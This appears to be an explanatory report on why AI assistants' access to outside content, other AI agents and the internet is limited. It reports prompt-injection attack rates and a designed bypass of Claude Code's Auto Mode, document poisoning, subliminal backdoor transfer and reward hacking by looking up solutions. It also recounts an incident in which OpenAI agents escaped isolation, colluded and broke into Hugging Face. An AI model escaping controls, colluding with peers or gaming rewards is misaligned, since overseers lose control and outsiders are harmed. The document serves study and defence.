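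Later models have done considerably better. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes a comparison from Anthropic's system card, the document in which a developer reports its tests of a model. It uses a Gray Swan benchmark. Gray Swan has since launched an independent tracker, which iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes. Both give the chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts:

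| Model | Developer | Success within 15 attempts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% | Anthropic's card, from Schneier |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% | Anthropic's card, from Schneier |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% | Anthropic's card, from Schneier |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% | Anthropic's card, from Schneier |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 2.3% | Gray Swan's tracker, from iAfrica |
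| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Nvidia | 94.3% | Gray Swan's tracker, from iAfrica |

The card and the tracker may use different attacks, so small differences between them mean little. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* describes the tracker's figure as the chance of compromise across 15 different attacks. This suggests a varied set of attacks, which is easier to resist than an attacker who studies each refusal and revises the next attempt. But the gap between 2% and 94% is too large to dismiss, so some models may need restrictions that seem excessive for others.

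Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports newer results published by OpenAI. GPT-6 Sol scored 99.99% against direct attacks and 97.13% against indirect ones, which arrive in outside content. If the second score is the share of attacks that failed, about one in 35 succeeded. Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 2.0% of the time with up to 15 attempts and 0.2% of the time with a single attempt. If OpenAI counted single attempts, the fair comparison would be with the 0.2% rate.

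An assistant may be vulnerable even if every attack in a test fails. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on the model's browser agent succeeded across 129 test scenarios. If those scenarios were independent trials, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. This estimate also assumes that future attacks will resemble the ones in the test.

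*The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a test that Anthropic commissioned of Auto Mode, a setting in Claude Code that replaces many of the user's approvals with an automatic check. An outside firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each and recorded an attack success rate of 0.00%. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then designed an attack specifically for Auto Mode, and it succeeded roughly 60 to 80% of the time. His sample was small, so the exact rate is uncertain, but even a few successes show that the 72 scenarios didn't cover every attack that works.

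### Why a small rate can still be too high

If an assistant handled ten million tasks a day involving outside text, and one in every 10,000 contained a hidden attack, it would face 1,000 attacks a day. At Opus 5's single-attempt rate of 0.2%, two would succeed each day, or more than 700 a year. If each attacker could try 15 times against each target, the rate would be 2.0%, or 20 successes a day. The volume of use is invented, but popular assistants have enough users for rare failures to happen regularly.

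The average can also understate the risk because attackers don't choose their methods and targets at random. Engineers can often plan around a random fault that occurs once in 1,000 uses. But an attacker who finds such a fault can repeat it and use it on a company's finance director rather than on a random user. He may also be able to buy access to the same assistant and practise on his own account, where failed attempts cost him little and alert nobody. By the time he sends the email, his chance of success could be far above the published rate.

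Willison considers a product that claims to stop 95% of attacks a failure by the standards of web security. Christodorescu and colleagues make the same point about a safeguard that correctly denies access 99% of the time, since attackers can search for the remaining 1%. Users can't always prevent an attack either. Cross cites EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could expose data without the user doing anything.

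Not every assistant needs the same limits, because developers have to consider both how often attacks succeed and what an attacker would gain. Two successful attacks a day on a search assistant with no private data might produce some odd answers, while two on email assistants could expose two people's correspondence.

### Could better defences replace the limits?

A critic could fairly say that these restrictions respond to the weaknesses of older models. Anthropic cut its 15-attempt rate by more than half between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. It has also already relaxed one limit by making Auto Mode the default for Claude Code on its Pro, Max and Team plans (Willison, 2026). If models continue to improve, blanket limits will prevent a lot of useful work to stop very few attacks.

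However, training doesn't guarantee that a model will resist attacks, and more training doesn't always help. Zorz (2026) reports in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack. A large collection of attacks may repeat the same one many times, so its size is a poor measure of how much a model has learned to resist. Christodorescu and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a provable defence on a component whose behaviour is probabilistic. According to The Decoder, OpenAI has also acknowledged that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

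The other approach is to keep outside text from controlling the agent's actions. Google DeepMind's CaMeL has the agent first write a short program to carry out the user's request. Ordinary software can then check which steps the program takes and where the data would go. For the medicine recall, the program might find the regulator's notice, extract the batch numbers and compare them with the one on the receipt. Even if the notice contained a hidden instruction to send an email, the program would have no step for doing so. Microsoft's FIDES is a similar design. Willison thought CaMeL was an advance after two and a half years of "alarmingly little progress" on prompt injection.

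This separation works best when each tool has a clear purpose, such as "send email". Many browser agents work through clicks and keystrokes, whose purpose is hard to tell. A fixed plan also makes it harder for an agent to follow a useful lead, such as the second problem report in the earlier example. The permissions an agent needs also change with the task. It needs to write in the comment box when the user asks it to comment on a report, but not when the user next asks for a summary. The agent could restart with new permissions, but it would lose the context of its earlier work.

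*Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (Tran, Dhesi and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting the controls in the network, where a hijacked agent can't alter them. A separate program would examine each message or request and allow it, refuse it or remove sensitive details. Fixed rules can stop an agent from contacting an unapproved service, but they can't stop it from sharing too much with an approved one. For instance, a health app may need the user's medical details, but a restaurant-booking service does not. Tran and colleagues therefore want to combine fixed rules with checks that consider context. They offer this as a reference design for further research, so how well it would work in practice is still unknown.

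CaMeL and the network design both still limit what an assistant can do, but unlike a blanket ban, their limits can fit the task. So the critic is partly right, because better defences can justify opening some connections, especially where an attacker could gain little. But the test results don't yet justify relying on training alone when an assistant has private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. Rehberger succeeded against a product for which an outside firm had recorded a rate of zero, which is a good reason for caution.

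### False information without hidden instructions

An assistant that ignores all instructions in outside documents could still repeat lies they contain. Many assistants search a collection of documents and add the closest matches to the model's input, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a review of research on attacks against AI agents, reports that a few planted documents can steer the answers to targeted questions. An attacker can add these documents to an open wiki or forum that the collection draws on, but may need an insider's help to reach a closed collection.

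Text planted in the documents an assistant searches can have no visible effect for a long time, until somebody asks the question it was written for. Suppose a seller with unsold stock publishes several pages stating that a recalled batch of medicine is safe. The assistant finds them, summarises them accurately and tells a user that she can keep taking her tablets. The assistant has used no private data, sent nothing to the attacker and taken no forbidden action, so neither blocking outgoing data nor monitoring for forbidden actions would have protected her.

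Meta considers misinformation in an answer one of the less serious results of prompt injection, and its Rule of Two does not try to prevent it. That seems reasonable for a restaurant recommendation but much less reasonable for medical advice.

Limiting the assistant to trusted sources would help more here. For example, it could accept recall notices only from the regulator and show the user the original notice. Checking a claim against several websites is less reliable, because one person can publish the same falsehood on all of them. An offline copy of the web would exclude anything planted after the copy was made, but it would keep earlier falsehoods even after their publishers had corrected them.

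It is less clear how often current assistants repeat planted claims, because the evidence in Dehghantanha's review dates from 2023 to 2025 and newer models may be better at judging sources. But resistance to prompt injection is poor evidence that they are, since a model can learn to ignore commands in outside text and still treat the text's claims as true.

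## Why limit an assistant's contact with other AI models?

An answer from another AI model can contain false claims or hidden instructions, just as a web page can. Unlike a web page, a model can also respond with counterarguments, hand the assistant part of its own task, or help with work the assistant could not do alone. If a developer later trains the assistant on the model's answers, they may change its behaviour in ways nobody could detect by reading them. When another company runs the model, that company receives the user's question, and the user may not know who is responsible for the reply.

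### Influence from other agents

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that had escaped their isolation controls during a cybersecurity test communicated with one another without permission and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes this partly to agents adopting goals from one another without consistently distrusting those goals.

One agent paused after recognising that it should not run code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and continued, although the second agent had no authority to grant it.

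Some agents read the messages, judged the activity unethical and refused to join in. Agents also sometimes restrained one another. When one asked the group whether it could email a dataset's owner to request access, another told it not to without explicit consent.

Joining in was much more common. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident for METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Of 533 agents active on the shared message board as the attack grew, over 90% quickly took part. The agents realised the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they expected it to help the group and were generally inclined to help their peers. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) quotes "task impossible, peers doing it" from the reasoning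 of one agent that continued.

The 90% figure doesn't measure how much the agents influenced one another. Most were copies of the same model, and many had the same kind of impossible task, so some might have made the same choice alone. The figure also leaves out the many agents in the test that never used the board. Wijk and colleagues had to rely heavily on AI agents to analyse the records and warn that these agents were often unreliable.

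Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, tested 23 models whose weights anyone can download. Each model answered a question alone, then again after reading what other models had supposedly said. The researchers wrote the other models' answers themselves, so they could isolate the effect of those models by changing them while keeping the question the same.

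The questions came from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test; GPQA, a set of difficult science questions; and SimpleQA, which asks for short facts without answer options. The table gives the percentage of initially correct answers that models changed to the peers' wrong answer.

| What the peers said | MMLU | GPQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One peer gave a wrong answer | 11.2% | 36.5% | 42.5% |
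| Most gave a wrong answer, but one was right | 15.3% | 46.0% | 54.9% |
| All four gave the same wrong answer | 22.8% | 54.8% | 71.0% |
| All four also gave a short reason | 24.9% | 54.9% | 74.2% |
| All four also claimed to be certain | 18.6% | 48.2% | 58.3% |

Some of the initially correct answers were lucky guesses, which a model has little basis for keeping. To reduce this problem, Hussain and Nielbo looked separately at answers that a model had kept when one peer was wrong. With four wrong peers, 14.7% of these answers still changed on MMLU and 34.4% on GPQA.

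Models conformed most when they had no way to work out the answer. On SimpleQA, they gave up 77.5% of correct answers that were numbers, compared with 59.8% of those that named a person. A model can't work out the batch number of a recalled product, so an assistant without the regulator's notice might easily give way to several other models that confidently give the wrong number.

How peers are labelled can also affect whether a model adopts their answer. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) showed 12 open-weight models the same wrong answer from seven peers. The models adopted it 13.3% of the time when the peers were unlabelled, 17.4% when they were labelled as AI assistants, and 11.8% when they were labelled as human. The difference between human and unlabelled peers could be due to chance. When Soffer and colleagues asked the models to reason step by step, conformity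 to unlabelled peers fell to 6.7% and most effects of the labels disappeared.

These experiments used test questions and invented peers, so they don't show how often a commercial assistant would adopt a harmful goal. Hussain and Nielbo also switched off built-in reasoning in most of their conditions, and a current assistant that reasons before answering may conform less. But the experiments show that peers can change a model's answer to the same question, which the records of the July incident alone cannot establish.

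A good argument against simply making models resist their peers is that the peers are sometimes right. Hussain and Nielbo measured how often models kept a correct answer when their peers were wrong, and how often they accepted a correction when their peers were right. The strongest earlier method for reducing conformity raised the first rate by 7.9 percentage points on MMLU but lowered the second by 15.3. Cutting off contact entirely is an extreme version of this tradeoff, because peers can then neither mislead the model nor correct it.

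Asking a model to work through the question first was the exception, but only on MMLU subjects where it could derive the answer. There, it improved resistance to wrong peers by 7.2 points and acceptance of correct peers by 9.6 points. It did not improve both on the other two tests.

The balance between good and bad influence also varies by model. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) compared the two in four small open-weight models, each of which saw answers from six simulated peers. The models abandoned 15.6% of their correct answers when the peers were divided and 62.9% when the peers were unanimously wrong. Unanimously correct peers had a much smaller effect, raising the rate at which the models fixed their own mistakes from 32.7% to 51.5%.

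Part of this difference may arise because the questions a model first gets wrong are probably harder. Individual models also varied widely around the average. Wrong peers overturned 95.5% of correct answers from one of the four models and only 18.4% from another. A developer therefore needs results for its own model before deciding how much contact with peers to allow.

OpenAI is now training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents. This addresses the failure more directly than training them to disagree more in general would. Still, the results on conformity give OpenAI a reason to test whether this training also makes its models worse at accepting legitimate corrections.

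### What models can do together

Developers usually test each model alone, but models used together may do things those tests didn't cover. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) found that people could produce harmful material more successfully by combining two models than by using either alone, even when each seemed safe when tested separately.

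A person can carry text from one model to another, so closing an assistant's connections would not prevent that kind of misuse. But closing them can prevent agents from combining their work without human involvement, as they did in July. According to Wijk and colleagues, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The group reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone.

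Some agents ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own task, because the results might help other agents. Nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work from a single coordinating agent, sometimes through intermediaries. As a result, an agent's original instructions no longer reliably showed what it was doing.

The incident is evidence that agents can become more capable together. It is weaker evidence that safe agents become dangerous together, because OpenAI had reduced the usual safeguards for the test and the agents had not each passed a safety test for this kind of work. The main model was also an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

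*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) argues that tests of single agents cannot predict collusion, information leaks between agents, or failures that spread between them. "Cannot predict" may be too strong, since an agent that leaks private data when it works alone is a poor choice for any group. But a good result for one agent doesn't establish that a group of them will behave well.

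Hammond and colleagues' *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) provides a wider classification with three ways in which groups of agents can fail:

- **Miscoordination:** Agents with compatible goals fail to work together. Two agents might each assume that the other has checked the batch number.
- **Conflict:** Agents pursue goals that clash, such as when several try to reserve a pharmacy's last box of a replacement medicine.
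- **Collusion:** Agents cooperate in a way that harms somebody else. Pricing agents for rival pharmacies might keep the price of the replacement high.

Hammond and colleagues also identify seven factors that can contribute to these failures: information asymmetries, network effects, selection pressures, destabilising dynamics, problems of commitment and trust, emergent agency, and multi-agent security. Emergent agency means that a group has goals or abilities that no single member has. The July agents' joint projects may be an example.

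Limiting communication doesn't reduce all of these risks. If two agents can't tell each other what they have done, they may both email the pharmacist or both leave the job undone. Competing pricing agents might learn to keep prices high just by watching one another's prices. *Institutional AI* (2026), which summarises the classification, notes that agents may coordinate through covert messages that simple oversight misses. Blocking the obvious channel therefore may not stop coordination.

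A developer could instead test the whole team, which is reasonable for a product with three agents and fixed roles but impractical if an assistant may contact any model it finds. Twenty models can form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, even without varying their instructions or tools. Testing every pair would still have missed much of what happened in July, when about 95% of the agents involved were copies of one model, because the number of copies mattered as well as the number of models.

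Better tasks could also give agents less reason to seek help. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from a set of 198 that none of its models had solved. It is training models to ask for clarification or stop safely when a task is broken or impossible. If that works, fewer agents will look for unauthorised help, though a difficult but solvable task might still give them a reason to.

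### Traits that pass through training data

Another model's answers can influence an assistant after the conversation ends if a developer trains the assistant on them. Cloud and colleagues (2025) reported that a model could acquire a trait from data that did not mention the trait, an effect they called subliminal learning.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes how such an experiment works. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, then have it continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They discard every reply that contains anything except numbers and separators, train a "student" model on the rest, and ask the student for its favourite animal. The student sometimes chooses the cat, even though its new training data contained only numbers.

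A preference for cats is harmless, but *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites work in which backdoors (hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers) passed from teacher to student in the same way. A developer who only reads the training text and removes anything suspicious could miss such a trait.

In Cloud and colleagues' experiments with numbers, the effect largely depended on the teacher and student sharing a base model, the model from which developers make more specialised versions. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) summarises their mathematical explanation. Suppose both models start with weights θ, and a small change, d, gives the teacher its trait, so its weights become θ + d. Under suitable conditions, training the student to imitate the teacher's outputs moves the student's weights partly in the direction of d. The student can therefore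 move towards the trait even when the outputs seem unrelated to it. If the student started from different weights, the same change might not produce the trait.

Later experiments disagree about how strict this condition is:

| Study | What the researchers tested | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) | Number sequences passed between OLMo and Qwen models, in both directions | No transfer of a preference for cats, dogs or tigers |
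| *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) | One million sequences from a Qwen teacher, given to Qwen and Llama students | The Qwen student chose cats in 57–80% of answers, and the Llama student in a few percent |
| *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* | Base models with different origins | Transfer did not require the same starting weights, training data, size or architecture |

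The Llama student never chose a cat in 1,000 answers before training, so choosing one even a few percent of the time afterward suggests some transfer. The main comparison used only one training run for each setting, but a smaller experiment with two runs per student found the same gap. Sharing a base model seems to make transfer through numbers much stronger, but a developer can't rely on a different base model to prevent it.

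Nief and colleagues doubt that subliminal learning is a dependable way to pass on a trait. They found the effect when they trained students with LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and learns a small correction to add to them, but not when they trained all the weights. The effect also depended on the student seeing similar instructions in training and testing. One student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when given the instructions from its training, but in 12.9% without them. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* reports transfer without LoRA, so it is also unclear whether the effect depends on LoRA.

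There is also some doubt about what the student learns. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* points out that an experiment with an owl-loving teacher can't show whether the student has acquired a liking for owls or just a stronger tendency to produce the concept. The difference matters to a developer worried about hidden dispositions.

Training an assistant on another model's outputs could pass on hidden traits, even if that model is a competitor's. Evidence from number sequences suggests the risk is greater with outputs from the developer's own related models. But assistants mostly exchange ordinary prose, and *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* cites work in which traits passed between model families through natural language.

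None of this requires a developer to stop its assistant from consulting another model, because reading an answer during a task doesn't change the assistant's weights. The developer could allow the consultation and exclude the answer from later training. To exclude it, the developer would need a reliable record of where each piece of text came from, which is much harder to keep if agents communicate through unapproved channels.

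### Where the user's information goes

When a user asks about her blood-pressure medicine, the assistant might pass her question to another company's model. To get a useful answer, it might include her dose, symptoms and other medicines. A second company would then have details that she chose to give to the first.

A web search can disclose private information too, but an assistant has reason to include more context in a request to another model because the model can use all of it. The second model might also share the details with a third. Tran and colleagues point out that safeguards on the first agent can no longer track the information once that agent has sent it to another.

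Under the proposal, an agent could share user data with another agent only with a permission that specifies the recipient, the type of data and the purpose. The user's organisation could withdraw that permission. For the recall question, the permission might cover the medicine's name and batch number but exclude the user's name and symptoms.

This kind of permission would keep much of the benefit of asking another model. The developer could also run a second model on its own servers, so the question would never reach another company. Confidentiality is therefore a stronger reason to restrict what an assistant sends, and to whom, than to ban it from consulting other models.

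Answers from another company's model can also create a contractual problem. A developer may be allowed to show them to users but not to train a model on them. If the provider's terms forbid customers from using outputs to build a competing model, the developer has to keep those answers out of its training data, even if they are accurate and contain nothing private. The assistant can't tell from an answer alone whether such terms apply, so someone has to check before it starts collecting answers.

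### Who is responsible for the answer?

Suppose the other company's model mistakenly replies that the user's batch is safe, and her assistant repeats this in its own words. She sees one answer under one company's name. If she complains, the assistant's developer may have reason to blame the other company for building the model that made the mistake, and that company may have reason to blame the developer for choosing to consult it. Neither may have the full record of what happened.

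Multi-agent researchers already recognise that it can be hard to trace an action to the agent behind it. *Institutional AI* cites work by Idowu and colleagues (2026) on how human rules against collusion might apply to AI agents. They identify this difficulty as one obstacle, and another is that agents, unlike people, don't have fixed identities. An operator can copy an agent, rename it or replace its model.

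It can be just as hard for the user to know which safeguards applied to an answer, and the software around the model can make a large difference. After the July incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model would compromise infrastructure during the same cyber evaluation. The rate of compromise could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's production software and standing instructions.

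This test concerned cyberattacks, so it provides no evidence about medical advice. It does show that the same model can behave very differently in another setting, which makes a familiar model name weak evidence about safety. An assistant might consult a model known from a carefully protected consumer product but reach a version without those protections.

Companies already depend on suppliers for many parts of their products, and customers don't expect to negotiate with each one. An assistant's developer could similarly take responsibility for the final answer, agree with the other model's supplier on who handles mistakes, and show the user which model contributed. These arrangements could work well when the developer has chosen and tested the supplier, but they offer little help when an assistant finds another model by itself and passes on its answer without telling anyone.

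### Teams of agents that developers approve

Many products rely on several agents that share a task, so treating every message between them as a danger would make little sense. OpenAI, which trains and sells such systems, says that communication between agents "is not problematic behavior on its own". It provides a tool through which its agents can delegate work and talk to one another. In July, however, agents with different tasks created their own way to communicate after OpenAI had tried to keep them apart.

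OpenAI's distinction supports restricting unauthorised contact rather than all contact. When a developer chooses which agents work with an assistant, it can test them together, limit what they share and decide who is responsible for the result. An assistant that uses separate agents for research and drafting may then be no harder to supervise than a single agent that does both.

Models may not learn this distinction reliably. OpenAI believes its agents' unauthorised communication grew out of their training for legitimate teamwork. They had learned to collaborate when they had a tool for it, and in rare cases they began to look for ways to collaborate without one. The agent that accepted "GO" as authorisation made a related mistake by treating a peer's encouragement as permission from someone in charge.

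Developers therefore can't let the agents decide who belongs to the team. The software that carries the agents' messages can accept only approved senders and require a person to approve actions that no agent has the authority to permit. These checks would have to apply to every available channel, since a rule in the official messaging tool doesn't affect messages sent elsewhere.

Approved agents can still mislead one another. If one misreads a recall notice and the others see its answer before giving their own, several may repeat the mistake and make it look well supported. Developers can reduce this risk by having each agent answer before it sees the others' answers. Qu and colleagues recommend that agents in multi-agent systems verify each other's answers instead of just counting how many agree. For the medicine recall, at least one agent should check the batch number against the regulator's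 notice, even if all the others agree that the tablets are safe.

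## Why does outside access make tests and training less reliable?

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions that developers use to measure and compare models. Suppose one contains 100 questions about dangerous drug combinations. A model can work out the answers to 40, and the answers to 20 of the other 60 are on the web. The model scores 40 without a search tool and 60 with one that finds every posted answer.

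The higher score measures the model's ability to look up answers as well as its knowledge of medicine. Suppose the developer has decided that a score of 55 is good enough for an assistant to advise patients without a pharmacist checking its advice. The assistant passes, but it would get only about 40 right on 100 similar questions that nobody has posted anywhere.

An assistant can legitimately use search, for example to answer a question about a recall by finding the regulator's notice. *CTFusion* (2026) discusses where to draw the line in security contests, in which players exploit weaknesses in practice systems to find hidden information. Human players normally begin by searching for related weaknesses and techniques, which is accepted. But a player who reads a published solution to the same problem skips the work that the problem is supposed to test.

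### How far search inflates scores

*Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) tested three search agents from Perplexity and counted the questions for which an agent retrieved a copy of the benchmark from Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets and models. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied medical benchmarks, mainly with Alibaba's Tongyi Deep Research, and used another model to judge whether the pages the agent read gave away the answer.

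| Benchmark | Type of question | Share of questions with a leak | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many fields | About 3.4% | Han and colleagues |
| GPQA | Difficult science | 1.9–4.2% | Han and colleagues |
| SimpleQA | Short facts | 1.0–1.2% | Han and colleagues |
| MedMCQA | Older medical exams | 24% | Wang and colleagues |
| MedQA | Older medical exams | 2.7% | Wang and colleagues |
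| MedXpertQA | Newer medical questions | 0.9% | Wang and colleagues |

How often an agent finds test answers online depends on the agent as well as the benchmark. When Wang and colleagues gave Google's Gemini Deep Research a sample of 100 MedQA questions, it opened pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of them. But Han and colleagues found that agents from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic almost never retrieved a link to Hugging Face. They suspected that the agents' tools could not read the site's dataset previews.

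The questions with leaked answers might also be easy, in which case a model could answer them correctly without the leak. Han and colleagues checked this by blocking Hugging Face and rerunning the affected questions, and accuracy fell by about 15%. If that means 15 percentage points, the score on the whole Humanity's Last Exam would fall by only about half a point. This could matter when two models are nearly tied, but it would not close the 2.2-point gap between the two OpenAI models the researchers give as an example.

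The true effect may be larger, because the researchers checked only for Hugging Face addresses that contained the benchmark's name. In another test, they limited the agents to pages from before each benchmark's release. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA were lower than with unrestricted search, which suggests that later copies and discussions of the questions had helped. But the scores were still well above those without search, so older pages were useful too.

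The MedXpertQA results also suggest that most of the benefit of search can be legitimate. Tongyi Deep Research scored 28.45% without search and 40.61% with it. Wang and colleagues found leaked answers for only 23 of the 2,450 questions. Even if each leak had turned a wrong answer into a right one, the leaks would explain less than one of the 12 points gained. However, the method they used to detect leaks misses some of them. On another benchmark, it caught 83.3% of the cases people had identified.

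A developer can't avoid the problem by turning off search when the benchmark measures search. BrowseComp, for example, asks for facts that are difficult to find on the web. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 corrects the model's BrowseComp scores after an improved detection system flagged 11 questions that a team of agents running the model had answered through "unintended solutions". When Anthropic blocked the leaks and ran the questions again, the agents still answered eight correctly, and the overall score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. In the same correction for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic reports that the agents answered five of 11 correctly the second time, and the score fell from 82.62% to 82.07%.

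These corrections cover only the cases that Anthropic's original system missed, so they don't show the full effect of leaked answers. Anthropic links them to an account of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that recognises a benchmark can search for the answers using the benchmark's name, whereas another model might find them only by accident.

The effect can be much larger when nobody filters the results. *Glasseek* (Pang, Su and colleagues, 2026) examined open-source search agents and labelled a run as leaked only if two checks agreed. One check looked for benchmark names and sites in the agent's requests, and the other compared the retrieved page with the question. For one agent, 11.2% of runs leaked, and blocking the leaks lowered its overall score from 63.4% to 58.3%.

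### When training rewards looking up the answer

Reward hacking means earning a reward in training without doing the task as intended. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) explains why coding tasks are prone to it. Developers often build these tasks from public software projects. They give the agent an old version of a project with a known bug, and reward it if its repair passes hidden tests. The project's programmers have already published their fix, so an agent with outside access may be able to copy it. The copied fix passes the same tests as a repair the agent works out itself, so training reinforces both copying and debugging.

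Suppose a model attempts such tasks 100 times. In 90 attempts it works on the bug, and 27 of these pass. In the other ten it looks up the fix, and nine pass. If each pass earns a reward of 1, the average reward is 0.36. Many training methods make an attempt more likely if its reward is above average and less likely if it is below. Attempts that look up the fix average 0.9, while attempts that work on the bug average 0.3. Training therefore makes the model more likely to look up fixes, even though most of its successes came from working on the bug.

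The numbers in this example are invented, but *The Verification Horizon* (2026) reports a similar pattern in coding agents. The agents retrieved some form of the existing solution in 4.32% of their attempts. These attempts passed 72.34% of the time, 12.35 percentage points above the baseline. The agents may have found solutions more often for tasks that were easier anyway, so retrieval may not explain the whole difference.

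Attempts in which agents looked for a fix in outside sources had a pass rate only 1.70 points above the baseline. This small difference is a reason to doubt that cutting off internet access alone would solve the problem, since solutions can also leak from inside the training environment. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on training a model by reinforcement learning, found 60 environments that gave the model some form of the reference answer. The answer most often leaked through text that the environment returned to the agent, such as feedback or error messages. The model often found another route after the developers closed one.

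Even a narrow connection can expose an answer. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), which describes the training of Xiaomi's model of that name, gives the example of an agent that was supposed to repair a software package but installed a newer release of it and copied the fix. An agent could do this in any sandbox that allows package downloads, even without general internet access.

Cheating is harder to correct in training than in a test. Anthropic could mark a few BrowseComp answers wrong and publish a new score, but training changes the model's weights, and a habit of looking for answers may carry over to other tasks. OpenAI named attempts to find solutions online as "a primary driver" of its July 2026 incident. It had also found that more elaborate cheating, such as searching for hidden files or evaluation code, increased during a training run that contributed to the main model involved. Training then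 reinforced this behaviour, and OpenAI thinks this may have made the model more likely to use similar methods in the cybersecurity test.

### What an isolated test can miss

A developer who tests a model without outside access may underestimate what it can do in use. Perplexity's most thorough agent roughly tripled its score on Humanity's Last Exam when it could search, and only a small part of that gain came from copies of the test on Hugging Face. Han and colleagues therefore warn against using offline benchmarks to judge what a model can do online.

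Suppose the 100 questions measured knowledge that would help someone carry out a cyberattack, and the developer required extra safeguards for any model that scored 50 or more. The model's offline score of 40 would put it below the limit, but a real attacker would let it search and would not care whether it worked out an answer or copied one. The score of 60 with search is therefore the better estimate for this decision. It was the wrong score to use for the medical assistant because patients will ask questions whose answers nobody has posted.

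Isolation can also hide how a model behaves. An agent without outside access can't submit a real form or contact a real person, so if a test finds no misbehavior, that may only mean the agent had no opportunity to misbehave. A simulated website can provide some of these opportunities, but the model might act differently if it believes the site is fake.

OpenAI reports that in 2026 its testing partner Irregular gave models a simulated security contest and told them they had no internet access. A mistake in the set-up had left them connected, and the fictional target in one test happened to have the same name as a real website. Attacking the target was the task in the simulation, but doing so on the live internet could harm a stranger. If the connection had been closed as intended, the test could not have shown whether the model would notice the difference between the simulated target and a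 real one.

OpenAI found in its study of metagaming that some models respected warnings more in real use than in comparable tests. An isolated test can therefore overstate how dangerous a model will be in use, as well as understate it. Developers can narrow the gap between behavior in tests and in real use by making tests more realistic, but they need some monitored use on live systems to measure it.

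### Comparing the remedies

The easiest remedy is to tell the agent not to look at certain sources. In *Wiki Live Challenge* (2026), research agents wrote articles, which the researchers compared with Wikipedia's. The instructions prohibited using Wikipedia, but some agents used it anyway, so the researchers had to filter out statements that cited the original article before they scored part of the test. Researchers can still use such an instruction to test whether a model follows rules, but they can't rely on it to keep the score accurate.

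**Blocking answer sites** is more dependable. Pang and colleagues built a filter that blocks known benchmark hosts and any web address containing a benchmark's name, and applies the same rules to search queries and results. The agent can still use the rest of the live web, so the test remains close to ordinary use. However, the filter can't block a copy that nobody knows about. Some benchmark makers include a marker string so that others can recognise copies, but Han and colleagues found copies with the marker removed. A broad block can also exclude useful material, since Hugging Face and the code-sharing site GitHub host documentation as well as answers.

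An offline web copy gives the developer a fixed collection of pages. The developer can search it for the test questions, remove the pages that contain them, and give every model the same material. A copy made before the benchmark's release also excludes anything posted about the benchmark later, but it may still contain the article or exam that a question came from. OpenAI built its copy to keep models away from other people's systems. A copy made for that purpose could contain many test answers unless someone removes them.

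Filters and offline copies don't help if the model already learned the answers in training. The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know* reports that one model, MiniMax M2.5, solved 44.5% of BrowseComp's tasks without a search tool. The same problem arises when a model in training bets on past events. In a cricket-betting environment described in *Avalon-M1*, the model won 61.8% of its bets, while the market's odds implied 57.5%. It may have remembered some of the results.

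Fresh questions make it less likely that a model has memorised the answers or can find the test's published answers online. LiveBrowseComp is a search benchmark that continually adds questions about recent information. The larger of the two search agents that Pang and colleagues trained scored 61.6% on BrowseComp but 31.3% on LiveBrowseComp. The newer questions may also be harder, so the difference can't be attributed to memorisation alone.

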